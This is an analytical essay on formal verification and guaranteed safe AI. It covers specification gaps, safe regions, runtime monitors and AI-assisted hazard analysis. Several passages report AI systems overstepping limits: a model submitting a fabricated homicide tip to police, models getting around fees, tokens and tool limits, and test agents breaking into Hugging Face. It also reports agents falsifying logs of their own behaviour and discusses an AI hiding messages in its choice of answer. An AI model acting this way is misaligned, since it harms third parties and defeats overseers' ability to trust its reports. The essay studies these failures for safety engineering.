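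It also assumes an AI that is indifferent to unlisted harm. Suppose the plant can also treat its waste, at a cost of 20 per unit. An AI that ignores the smoke won't treat any, because burning even the ninth unit adds only 17 to the cost. If the AI counts each unit of smoke as an extra cost of 10, the cheapest choice is to burn 5 units and treat 4, with 1 still going to the river. The air is then no worse than before the limit, although the specification still doesn't mention air.

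Real AI systems are probably more indifferent in some cases than in others. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which its models had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. In one test, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model wrote that real-world harm was now more likely, but went ahead anyway. In some of the original incidents, however, the models had tried to stop the task.

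An incomplete specification isn't always unsafe. The specification for a file decompressor doesn't need to cover air pollution. At the plant, a filter on the chimney could make the smoke harmless even if no written property covered it. To show that a gap is dangerous, someone has to show that the system can cause the omitted harm and that nothing else is likely to prevent it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that research on specification errors can establish that a particular kind of failure happens, but doesn't by itself give a probability of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human influence. Getting from an initial failure to one of those outcomes takes several steps, such as the harm spreading and people failing to stop it, and each step needs its own argument. An illness in the town downwind takes far fewer steps, so it is easier to argue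 that ordinary gaps should be taken seriously.

### A false murder tip and a break-in

Two sets of incidents in 2026 illustrate the difference between a new kind of harm and a new route to harm. Neither set involved a formally verified system, so the incidents aren't evidence of how well a proof would have worked.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and got around limits in their own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

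Claude Haiku 4.5 had the very open-ended task of thinking up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used a Philadelphia police form to send in a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. It had invented the sighting, and the page contained no description. The tip went to spam and the police never investigated it, but if they had received it, it might have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person.

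Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions from Anthropic's report. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions" and did not mention giving false information to the police.

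A sensible person might read "destructive" in the rule as covering a false murder tip, but a verifier would need a definition, and engineers thinking of deleted files would probably have written one about deleted files. Under that definition, the tip would be a new kind of harm. The wider range of actions made this harm possible, because a model that could only read web pages couldn't have sent the tip.

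Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. This explanation is also consistent with an indifferent AI. The company didn't notice the tip until 28 September, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The cases with fees and tokens look more like new routes. A fee is already a restriction, although it was set by the website's owner, not by Anthropic. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as working around a restriction instead of stopping.

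The second set of incidents was more serious. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an account by outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents also tampered with the records of their own behaviour, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified entries.

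The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. The break-in was therefore a new route to something already off limits, and OpenAI's barriers didn't block it.

A proof that treated each agent as isolated would have relied on a false world model. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so studying one agent would have been misleading. One agent set up the main message board on 8 July and used it to ask for help with a task that was impossible by mistake. When OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, many of them found the board and joined in. These later agents started work in surroundings that earlier agents had changed in ways OpenAI had not planned for.

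### Checking an AI's plans one step at a time

Researchers have started to build software that checks what AI agents plan to do. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of such attempts, all about agents in which a language model chooses the actions. They treat a plan as a list of actions, and the software has to check whether the whole list satisfies a safety property, such as the rule that authentication must come before access to data.

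The most mature method checks actions while the agent is running. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. But its guarantees cover only a single step or a few steps ahead, which is a serious limitation for long tasks. A checker that looked at each release into the river separately and refused any over 1 unit would allow ten 1-unit releases in a day. The valve controller in the earlier proof avoids this because it keeps a running total.

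It is easy to keep a running total of waste. It would be much harder to keep one for an agent that slowly misleads a customer over twenty emails, each of them accurate, because someone would first have to decide what to add up.

Blocking unsafe steps also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish safely. In a study of agents that carry out transactions for users, the checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the checker blocked one unsafe action, the agents found other unsafe routes. If each unsafe attempt has an independent 6% chance of getting past the checker, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 46% chance of getting at least one through.

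The 5% figure excludes tasks that the agent failed to finish or got wrong, as well as harmful ones, so the other 95% didn't necessarily end in harm. But an agent that rarely finishes anything gives users a reason to switch the checker off.

The survey identifies specification as the main bottleneck. People state requirements in ordinary language and must translate them into a formal language before a verifier can use them. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the original meaning. Dantas and colleagues note that translations like these are usually valid in form even when their meaning is wrong. A verifier would accept such a translation and might then prove the wrong property.

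Open-ended tasks make this problem worse because they need many more properties. If a specification had just five requirements, and each translation had an independent 34% chance of being right, all five would be right only about once in 200 attempts. People would have to check the translations, which would leave them less time to look for missing properties.

These numbers are likely to change. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area, and they expect further studies to change the figures substantially. Newer models may well translate better than those in that benchmark.

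## Can a specification rule out harms that nobody named?

Engineers can list what a system may do and forbid everything else, rather than trying to list every harmful action. Similarly, a doorman with a guest list can turn away a troublemaker nobody has heard of. This approach blocks some harms that nobody named, and it is probably the best reply to the objection that a list of hazards is never complete.

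### Sealed tanks and safe regions

Suppose the chemical plant's operators drop the river limit and require all waste to go into sealed tanks. Each day r units of waste go into the river, a into the air, t into the tanks and e anywhere else, so

r + a + t + e = 10,

and none of these amounts can be negative. If t = 10, the other three must be zero. The rule closes the chimney without mentioning it. It also closes routes that the operators never thought of, such as a lorry that dumps waste in a wood, because those all count towards e.

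The rule works because waste doesn't disappear. The operators can weigh the tanks every morning and evening, and if the weight has gone up by only 9 units, they know that 1 unit has escaped, even if they don't know where. Few of the things people care about can be measured this way. A company can't calculate how much its AI has misled customers, for example, because there is no fixed daily total of honesty to compare against.

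Nora Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme, expects specifications for guaranteed safe AI often to take this form. Engineers mark out a *safe region* S, which is the set of states the system may be in, and separately a goal G, the set of states in which its job is done. The AI then has a *reach-avoid* problem: it must reach G without ever leaving S. In symbols, every history x₀, x₁, x₂, … that the world model allows must have some step n with

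xₙ in G, and x₀, x₁, …, xₙ all in S.

At the plant, G could be the states in which the week's order is ready to ship. An AI that shuts everything down on Monday keeps the waste out of the river but fails the specification, because it never reaches G. (The formula stops applying once the order is ready, so the operators would also require the plant to stay in S afterwards.)

But engineers can define the safe region S only in terms of the variables in their world model. Call these variables x and everything else about the world y. A rule that keeps x inside S allows any value of y. If the plant's model tracks only where the waste goes, all 10 units can go into the tanks while warm cooling water kills the fish and the pumps keep the town awake. A worker can suffocate while cleaning a tank without breaking the rule either. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise says that constraints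 on an AI planner cannot protect anyone from a hazard the designers left out.

### Approved programs

An agent that writes and runs its own programs needs a different sort of list. Its developers could ban known dangerous programs, or they could allow only approved ones. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that either kind of list gives imperfect safety. They count a program as dangerous if it does the same thing as some given dangerous program, however differently someone has written it. One of their main proofs goes roughly like this:

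1. Take a harmless program p for which no method can always predict whether it will finish. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem guarantees that such programs exist.
2. Build an agent that runs p on whatever input it receives and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q.
3. This agent is unsafe on exactly those inputs for which p finishes.
4. A checker that could always predict whether the agent is unsafe could therefore also predict whether p finishes, which is impossible.

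A list of banned programs is also easy to evade, because anyone can rewrite a program in infinitely many ways without changing what it does. A list of approved programs avoids that problem, but caution makes it less useful. If a computer can check the list and the list admits nothing dangerous, it must also exclude some harmless programs. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that a sound guard can only accept less as its designers allow for more possible worlds.

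The impossibility applies to a checker that must work for every agent, and engineers can choose to build only agents they know how to check. The plant's valve controller, for example, works no matter what program the AI runs. Franco and Gershenson also show that the question has a computable answer when the agent's memory and running time are limited, although computing it may take too long to be practical.

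Their theorem covers new routes to a harm that someone has already identified, because it starts from a given dangerous program. They deliberately leave open what makes a program dangerous, and they use an example to show why. Alice and Bob may agree that a program is safe because neither sees any effect from it, even though it harms Eve. Even a perfect checker would pass that program if only Alice and Bob had written the specification.

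### Keeping a way back

Ammann also suggests proving that the system a powerful AI controls stays *recoverable*, meaning that a backup can still bring it to safety. This is easier than proving that the AI itself is safe. Aircraft engineers already use this idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex design, in which a monitor checks whether the system is approaching limits that engineers set in advance. If it is, a backup takes over from the main controller. In a system that stops fighter jets from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

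The original design needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, which can be hard to build. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. Both controllers can be neural networks that nobody has verified, because a third component, the decision module, always holds a plan that it has already checked. The system repeats these steps:

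1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with that command and ends with one the system can safely repeat forever.
3. The decision module uses a model of the system to work out everywhere the plan could lead.
4. If the plan can never leave the *admissible states*, which are those that satisfy all the listed constraints, the module stores it in place of the old plan. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
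5. The module carries out the first command of the plan it has stored.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the admissible states, whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only safe ones. The proof is a short induction. If the stored plan is safe now, the rest of it is still safe after one command, and the module can only replace it with another safe plan. In one of their tests, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. Two collided without the decision module, but with it they all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

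For example, suppose the plant's sealed tanks can hold 100 units in total, a normal day adds 10, and nobody is sure when the next lorry will come to empty them. After an order to stop, the reactions take two more days to finish and add 10 more units each day. The backup plan is always "one more normal day, then stop".

| In the tanks this morning | After one more normal day | After then stopping | Decision |
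|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 90 | Accept |
| 70 | 80 | 100 | Accept |
| 80 | 90 | 110 | Reject, and stop now |

On the last morning the module falls back on the rest of the previous day's plan, which is to stop, so the tanks fill to exactly 100 units and don't overflow. This happens whether the AI tried to continue because of a bug, a hacker or a reason nobody has thought of, so the design protects against unforeseen causes of an overflow.

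It doesn't protect against any harm that the operators left out when they defined the admissible states. If the constraints don't cover air quality, an AI can fill the town with smoke every day and still keep the plant "recoverable" in this sense. The backup plan can also cause a harm that nobody listed. If the plant makes the chlorine for the town's drinking water, stopping it may leave people with nothing safe to drink. Mehmood and colleagues note that plans of this kind are easy to find for systems that people consider safe to land or stop, but somebody has to judge whether landing or stopping is safe.

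The backup's specification may also be narrower than the main one. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that meets a full specification in the traffic scenarios its designers modelled and only a smaller core specification outside them. That may be all anyone can promise with weaker assumptions, but it leaves the car with fewer guarantees in unfamiliar surroundings.

Recoverability does help indirectly with unlisted hazards, because it keeps open the option of stopping. Once a doctor notices that people in the town are ill, the operators can order a shutdown knowing that this won't make the tanks overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it has to shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The operators could use each renewal to add a missing property. Neither measure undoes harm that happens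 before anyone notices.

### Leaving the world as it was

A broader kind of specification limits how much the AI may change. Engineers use the world model to predict what would happen if the AI did nothing, then require the real outcome to stay close to that. If xᵢ is the value of variable i with the AI running and xᵢ⁰ is its value with the AI idle, they require

|xᵢ − xᵢ⁰| ≤ dᵢ

for every variable except those the AI's job is to change, where dᵢ is the largest change they will accept.

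A rule that limits changes to listed variables has an advantage over a list of harms. An engineer who doesn't know that warm water kills fish can still list the river's temperature and keep it from changing by more than half a degree. The rule then protects the fish even though nobody recognised the harm. Engineers still need to list the things that could change, but that is easier than listing everything that could hurt somebody. If they don't think of noise, the rule won't limit the noise from the pumps.

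Comparison with doing nothing also allows harm through neglect. If the tanks would leak without attention, an AI that lets them leak has changed nothing and so satisfies the rule. Ammann's plan for the Safeguarded AI programme mentions a related but less demanding specification, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. To use it, someone has to define the harmful outcomes first.

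Dalrymple and colleagues mention another conservative option, which is to require that the AI has no *incentive* to influence the outside world. This would rule out an AI that misleads the town's doctors about the smoke to keep the plant open, but it wouldn't necessarily rule out the smoke itself. An AI that burns waste to save money gains nothing from the effect on the town's air, so it can cause that effect as a by-product without having any incentive to.

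Ammann proposes limiting the AI's influence by restricting how many answers it can give. If 1,024 schedules for the plant would all pass the verifier, an AI can hide a 10-bit message in its choice among them, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the verifier also demands a proof that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline. This is a strong protection against an AI smuggling a message past its operators, and it works without any model of what the message might do.

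It does not protect against a correct answer that is harmful. In the earlier cost example, burning 9 units was the only choice with the lowest cost, so an AI with no discretion would have had to recommend it.

### Is the problem only moved?

In Ammann's view, guaranteed safe AI suits domains that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and it doesn't ensure 100% safety or give an AI good goals. Ammann thinks many narrow applications could still add up to wide protection, especially for critical infrastructure.

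That scope is reasonable, but it is narrower than the original proposal's. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Ammann, described their strategies as a way of "solving this problem in general" and wanted assurances for advanced systems in open-ended environments. If the method works only in closed domains, its supporters can't use the dangers of general AI as the main reason to fund it unless they explain how the closed domains help with those dangers.

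A domain can also be well understood for one purpose and not for another. Engineers can predict very accurately how power flows through a grid, but those predictions would not reveal a problem if an AI kept every line within its limits and cut off the same poor district whenever electricity was short.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the architecture merely moves the problem. This applies to every method above, but moving a problem is worthwhile if the new problem is easier. Weighing the tanks is much easier than listing every place where waste could go. For an AI with an email account and a budget, listing every variable it could change is probably not much easier than listing the harms.

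Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by arguing that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can do that, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This argument is somewhat persuasive for harms that an AI plans. But an AI doesn't need to understand anything to cause harm by accident, and the plant's AI can make people ill without any model of their lungs.

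Andrew Dickson, another critic, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land it. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%. The proofs about Perseverance's code did not cover the other four-fifths of the risk, which includes short circuits and the landing itself.

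Dickson expects any guarantee about AI in the physical world to apply only to rough approximations of that world, over short periods, because the most serious threats would be too complex to model and nobody would have detailed enough data about the starting conditions. Ammann replies that a sound over-approximation needs to be accurate but not exact. This answers the objection about precision well, but it doesn't add properties that are missing from the specification.

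The two sides mostly agree about chatbots. Dickson points out that nobody can know in advance who will read a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it, so a modeller can't tell which parts of the world to include in the model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context. The two sides still disagree about how much useful work lies in the domains that people can model.

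A team can do Hatfield-Dodds's alternative, direct threat modelling, in an afternoon, and it can cover worries that nobody knows how to formalise, such as an AI that slowly wears down a customer's judgement. But the people who list the threats may miss as much as the HAZOP teams did. If the plant's operators worry only about the river, their threat model will leave out every other harm. Hatfield-Dodds's own testing library has the same limitation, because it searches for inputs that break the properties its users write.

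Threat modelling also can't check ten trillion sequences of actions, whereas a verifier can do so with one invariant. Because the two methods miss different things, a team with time for both should use threat modelling to look for kinds of harm and a verifier to look for ways those harms could happen. If the team has time for only one, a proof is the better choice while the harm it addresses causes most of the risk. Once that harm no longer does, an afternoon of threat modelling is better.

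### The turn towards cybersecurity

Dickson also suspected that AI would make a big difference to formal verification only when it was too late, a doubt that later events have partly weakened. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the British research agency ARIA, David Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple then ran ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which had planned to pay a team to develop AI for its methods but dropped the plan because many of the necessary abilities now seemed likely to arrive anyway. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and was more sceptical about models and specifications, which the programme still treats as open research problems.

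The programme also cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications. Ammann's team is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme gave the speed of AI progress as its reason, so the decision isn't evidence that safe regions fail in the physical world. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices later, but for now the programme will mostly test its methods on software, where a model can include nearly everything relevant.

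Another advantage of cybersecurity is that its proofs need a narrower model. To prove that outsiders can't take over a helicopter's computer, engineers need to model the computer and what attackers can do to it, but proving that the helicopter's software will never harm other people would require a model of those people too. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, held up under sustained attack by testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

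In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall that accepts messages only from the control room blocks every attack from any other sender, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But it would still let through an order to open a dam's gates at the wrong moment if the order came from the control room's own computer, whether an intruder or a tired employee sent it.

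### Proving that DNA is safe

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA to order should have to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds noted in the talk that biologists don't yet know what all the DNA in the human body is, and that a proof would also need quantum chemistry calculations far beyond current science. Dickson thought a proof would require simulating an entire human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

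Ammann replies that showing a virus can't cause an illness doesn't require predicting the illness's course. To cause illness, a virus has to use its proteins to get into human cells. The machine could therefore compare the proteins that a sequence codes for with those on the surface of human cells, and refuse the sequence if any combination might let a virus in. This test is a sound over-approximation, since it would refuse everything that could infect people along with some things that couldn't, including some helpful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the full plan is too hard for current technology.

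If it worked, it would be a clear improvement on a list of banned pathogens, because it would stop a virus that no biologist had catalogued. It is also a much smaller problem than simulating a whole body, so Dickson's comparison seems too demanding. Dickson's point about the machine itself is better, because a customer with a valid proof would still have to check whether the machine on the bench was the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes.

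But Ammann's property is also narrower than the one Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. "Cannot infect humans" doesn't mean "safe for humans", and neither mentions crops or livestock. A machine with a perfect proof that its products can't infect people could still make something that destroys a harvest. Dalrymple and colleagues word their example more broadly, to exclude pathogens, toxic chemicals and anything else that could damage human health. That wording arguably covers a crop disease, since famine damages human health. The verifier couldn't account for this, though, because the world model in their example covers how molecules cause disease and doesn't include farms. Engineers could add models of wheat and cattle, but the proof would still leave out harm to anything they forgot to model, such as bees.

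## What can find the hazards that a specification missed?

A team that left bees out of its specification can discover the omission either by searching the specification for gaps before the machine starts work, or by noticing afterwards that bees are dying.

### Asking an AI what is missing

The simplest way to look for missed hazards is to show a language model the specification, describe the system and ask what else could hurt someone. These models have been trained on many accident reports, and most current ones would probably list smoke if asked about a plant with a furnace.

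An AI can also look for cases that satisfy the specification but seem harmful to a person. These are the opposite of a verifier's counterexamples. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems in roughly this way, to show people surprising consequences of what they have written. At the chemical plant, the search could go like this:

1. A program picks a day that the river limit allows. It prefers extreme ones, such as no waste in the river and 10 units up the chimney.
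2. A language model describes that day in ordinary words and adds details that the world model lacks, such as the town downwind.
3. A person decides whether the day would be acceptable.
4. If it wouldn't, the engineers add a property that forbids it, and the program picks again.

People can often recognise a harm that they wouldn't have thought to list, so judging a case is easier than writing a specification. The second step matters because if the world model leaves out air, its description of the day would be only "nothing in the river", and people judging that description would see no harm.

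The search can't prove that the specification missed nothing. If a person reviews 50 days chosen at random from those the specification allows and accepts them all, the engineers can be 95% confident that this person would reject fewer than about 6% of the allowed days. But the plant's AI doesn't choose its days at random, so every day it produces may be one the person would reject.

### What trials of AI hazard analysis have measured

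The most useful figure would be the share of known hazards that a model finds by itself, but researchers have mostly measured other things. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on a whole HAZOP, giving each the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they wrote were valid. Google's Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet, of which about 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates. The similarity score doesn't measure the share of the expert's hazards that a model found, because a worksheet can resemble an expert's without containing the same hazards.

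For STPA, *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) measured the share of system components that models found, not the share of hazards. Chen and Fleming built a set of test cases from 100 patents and had models list the sensors, controllers and actuators in each, as a first step towards finding unsafe actions. On average, models found 65.6% of the components with one query and 92.1% with four queries combined. This task takes careful reading but little imagination, because the document names every component.

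If each query had missed components independently, four queries together would have missed 0.344⁴, or 1.4%, of them. They actually missed more than five times as many, presumably because some components were hard to spot however the researchers worded the question. Each further query helps, but less than the one before.

Other STPA results are less encouraging. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, when used alone, did not follow up on their earlier answers, which is a serious fault in a method whose steps build on each other. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a more structured process where engineers review the model's work at set points. On a manufacturing example, this process did better than a plain chatbot, but its analysis was still less complete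 than that of experts working without AI. Several of these trials used models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

The best evidence that language models can find unlisted hazards comes from FMEA, the method that starts from the ways each part can fail. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) studied a program that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already analysed the program twice, and the larger analysis listed 290 possible failures. A team of physicists, developers and quality engineers then used four models to look for more. The models produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed.

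The team rated only three of the 79 as high-risk. In the worst, staff assume that the software has already done all the safety checks, so they skip their own. The other two also concern who is responsible for checking. Suokas and Pyy found that human and management factors like these were the hardest for the older methods to identify. But the experts chose the prompts and threw out the bad suggestions, and nobody tried the same exercise without a model, so the experts might have found some of the 79 just by looking again. The team also removed every failure that was already on the old lists, so the study doesn't show how many known failures the models would have found.

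So far the clearest advantage of AI is speed. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a process, still in development, that writes about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin also note that few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison, which helps explain why figures for the share of known hazards that AI finds are so hard to find.

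A hazard on the list can also get lost if someone rates it as harmless. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 3,000 car-industry cases, all about a motor that pushes the car when it shouldn't. They told nine models about the failure and the driving situation, and asked what could happen and how serious it was. With worked examples to follow, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. None scored above 0.2 for matching the experts' account of how the accident would happen, often because the model left out an important detail of the situation. The models also gave the lowest rating, which calls for no special safety measures, to 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated higher. That share rose to 41.0% when the models were asked to write out their reasoning first.

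### Omissions that people and models share

An AI model is most useful if it finds the hazards that people miss. Suppose a team finds 85 of a system's 100 hazards, and a model typically finds 65% of hazards. If the two miss hazards independently, the model will find about 10 of the 15 that the team missed. But the model learned from reports that similar engineers wrote, so those 15 may be harder for it to find. If it has a 20% chance of finding each one, it will find about three.

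Relying on old records can limit a search for hazards. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses safety reports submitted voluntarily to NASA by pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The user names a bad outcome, such as a damaged aircraft, and a language model suggests a combination of weather, equipment and human factors that could lead to it. Each suggestion gets a plausibility score, which is higher if more of its factors have occurred together before. Mascia and colleagues use "novel" to mean a new combination of factors, not a previously unknown failure. The tool can therefore find new routes to a harm the user has named, but not a new kind of harm. Voluntary reports also come from people who noticed something and survived to report it, so the worst events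 are probably under-represented.

Using several models helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a similar pattern in forecasts on 568 questions, where the errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data is one possible reason.

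People may still be better than AI models at thinking of something unusual. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared unusual uses for a brick from 240 people and 66 models. The people's ideas were more varied, and human raters judged the ideas least like the models' to be more original. In a similar test with a fork, people who worked with GPT-4 produced less varied ideas than people who worked alone. None of these studies involved hazard lists, so they only suggest what might happen with one.

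The order in which people and models work could also matter. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an engineer who starts from an AI's list will mostly check what is on it and will doubt any hazard the AI didn't mention. Siddique illustrates this with an engineer who, working alone, finds 85% of hazards and an AI that finds 65%.

| Who does what | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
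| One engineer reviews the AI's list | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| One engineer makes a list, then asks the AI for additions | 90% |

Siddique assumed the values behind these percentages rather than measuring them, so they illustrate the argument but don't show how large the effect is. By the same formula, starting from the AI's list beats the engineer alone only if the AI finds at least 84% of hazards by itself. (Siddique gives 74%, which seems to be a mistake.) In the second row, nearly all of the missing 12% are hazards that the three engineers and the AI all overlook, so a fourth engineer with the same background would add almost nothing.

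Asking people for hazards before asking an AI seems sensible even without exact figures, because it takes little effort and people can't forget the AI's list once they have seen it. In the radiotherapy study, the experts finished their own lists before anyone consulted a model.

### Testing for unknown dangers

Car makers have a similar problem with automated driving. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers from a car in which nothing has broken, such as a camera that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

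| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers deal with a known unsafe scenario by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, until the risk is acceptable. To find unsafe scenarios they don't know about, they drive on public roads, run simulations and combine difficult conditions, such as low sun and a wet road. Each discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 (unknown and unsafe) to Area 2 (known and unsafe), where they can fix it. Nobody knows how big Area 3 is, so they continue until they have evidence that the dangers left in it are acceptably rare.

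The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how often hazards that testing missed will occur. Suppose test cars meet six kinds of unsafe scenario in a million kilometres, four of them only once, and the engineers fix all six. If real roads are like the test roads, cars will still meet new kinds of unsafe scenario about four times per million kilometres.

This method suits cars because everybody recognises a crash, and the unknown scenarios are mostly new ways for one to happen. The smoke at the chemical plant is different because the operators already know that the AI burns 9 units a day. If they think only about the river, they will classify burning as Area 1, known and safe. Testing the plant in unfamiliar situations won't correct that mistake, because the hazard is in a familiar one.

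### Watching the plant run

Once a system is in use, a *runtime monitor* can watch it and trigger a fallback when observations leave the expected range. The monitor repeats the same steps:

1. It uses the world model to predict a range for each measurement.
2. It reads the sensors.
3. It compares the readings with the predictions.
4. If a reading is out of range, it stops the system or hands control to a backup.

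For example, if groundwater that the plant's model leaves out raises the river gauge to 3, the monitor shuts the plant down. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that approximates soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate the springs are, but a monitor could detect when real balls bounce differently than in the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

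If the model is a sound over-approximation, a reading outside its range should be impossible, so a single such reading shows that the model or the sensor is wrong. A model that gives only likely ranges is harder to use. If 99.9% of readings should be in range and the gauge takes one reading a minute, there will be about 1.4 false alarms a day, and the operators may start to ignore them.

Suppose the model includes the chimney and correctly predicts that 9 units will go into the air. A sensor in the chimney reads 9. The reading matches the prediction, so no alarm sounds, and the town breathes the smoke. If the model leaves out the air, there is no prediction to compare with a reading, and probably no sensor either. The monitor only checks the model for errors, so it can't detect that a property is missing from the specification.

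A monitor might still raise an alarm by luck. If the model predicts that 40 people will come to work and only 25 do because the rest are ill, the monitor will detect that something is wrong but won't identify the cause.

Simpler safeguards also depend on specifying what counts as unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider guaranteed safe AI speculative and prefer to surround an AI with conventional components that guard against its mistakes. They acknowledge that this approach depends on well-defined safety requirements, because the components have to recognise when something has gone wrong.

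To notice the smoke, the operators need to measure harm independently of the world model. For example, they could ask the town's clinic how many patients come in with breathing trouble. This count can reveal hazards that nobody has named, because it rises no matter what is making people ill.

But counting patients can take weeks to reveal a hazard. Suppose the clinic normally sees 20 such patients a week, and the smoke raises this to 30. Weekly numbers ordinarily vary by 4 or 5 (√20 ≈ 4.5), so one bad week could be chance. After four weeks the clinic has seen 120 patients instead of 80. That excess of 40 is well beyond the ordinary variation of about 9, so somebody should investigate. The count doesn't identify the cause, though, and it would miss harm to the bees or a cancer that takes twenty years to develop.

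### Would a real guarantee need a monitor?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but argues that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. On this view, anyone who plans for a monitor doubts the proof.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that every guarantee depends on assumptions, and that a monitor can check some of them. Ammann describes monitors as an extra layer of defence in case the model doesn't match the world. *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have approved for certain conditions. If visibility gets worse than they assumed, the car has to detect this and determine how it affects safe driving.

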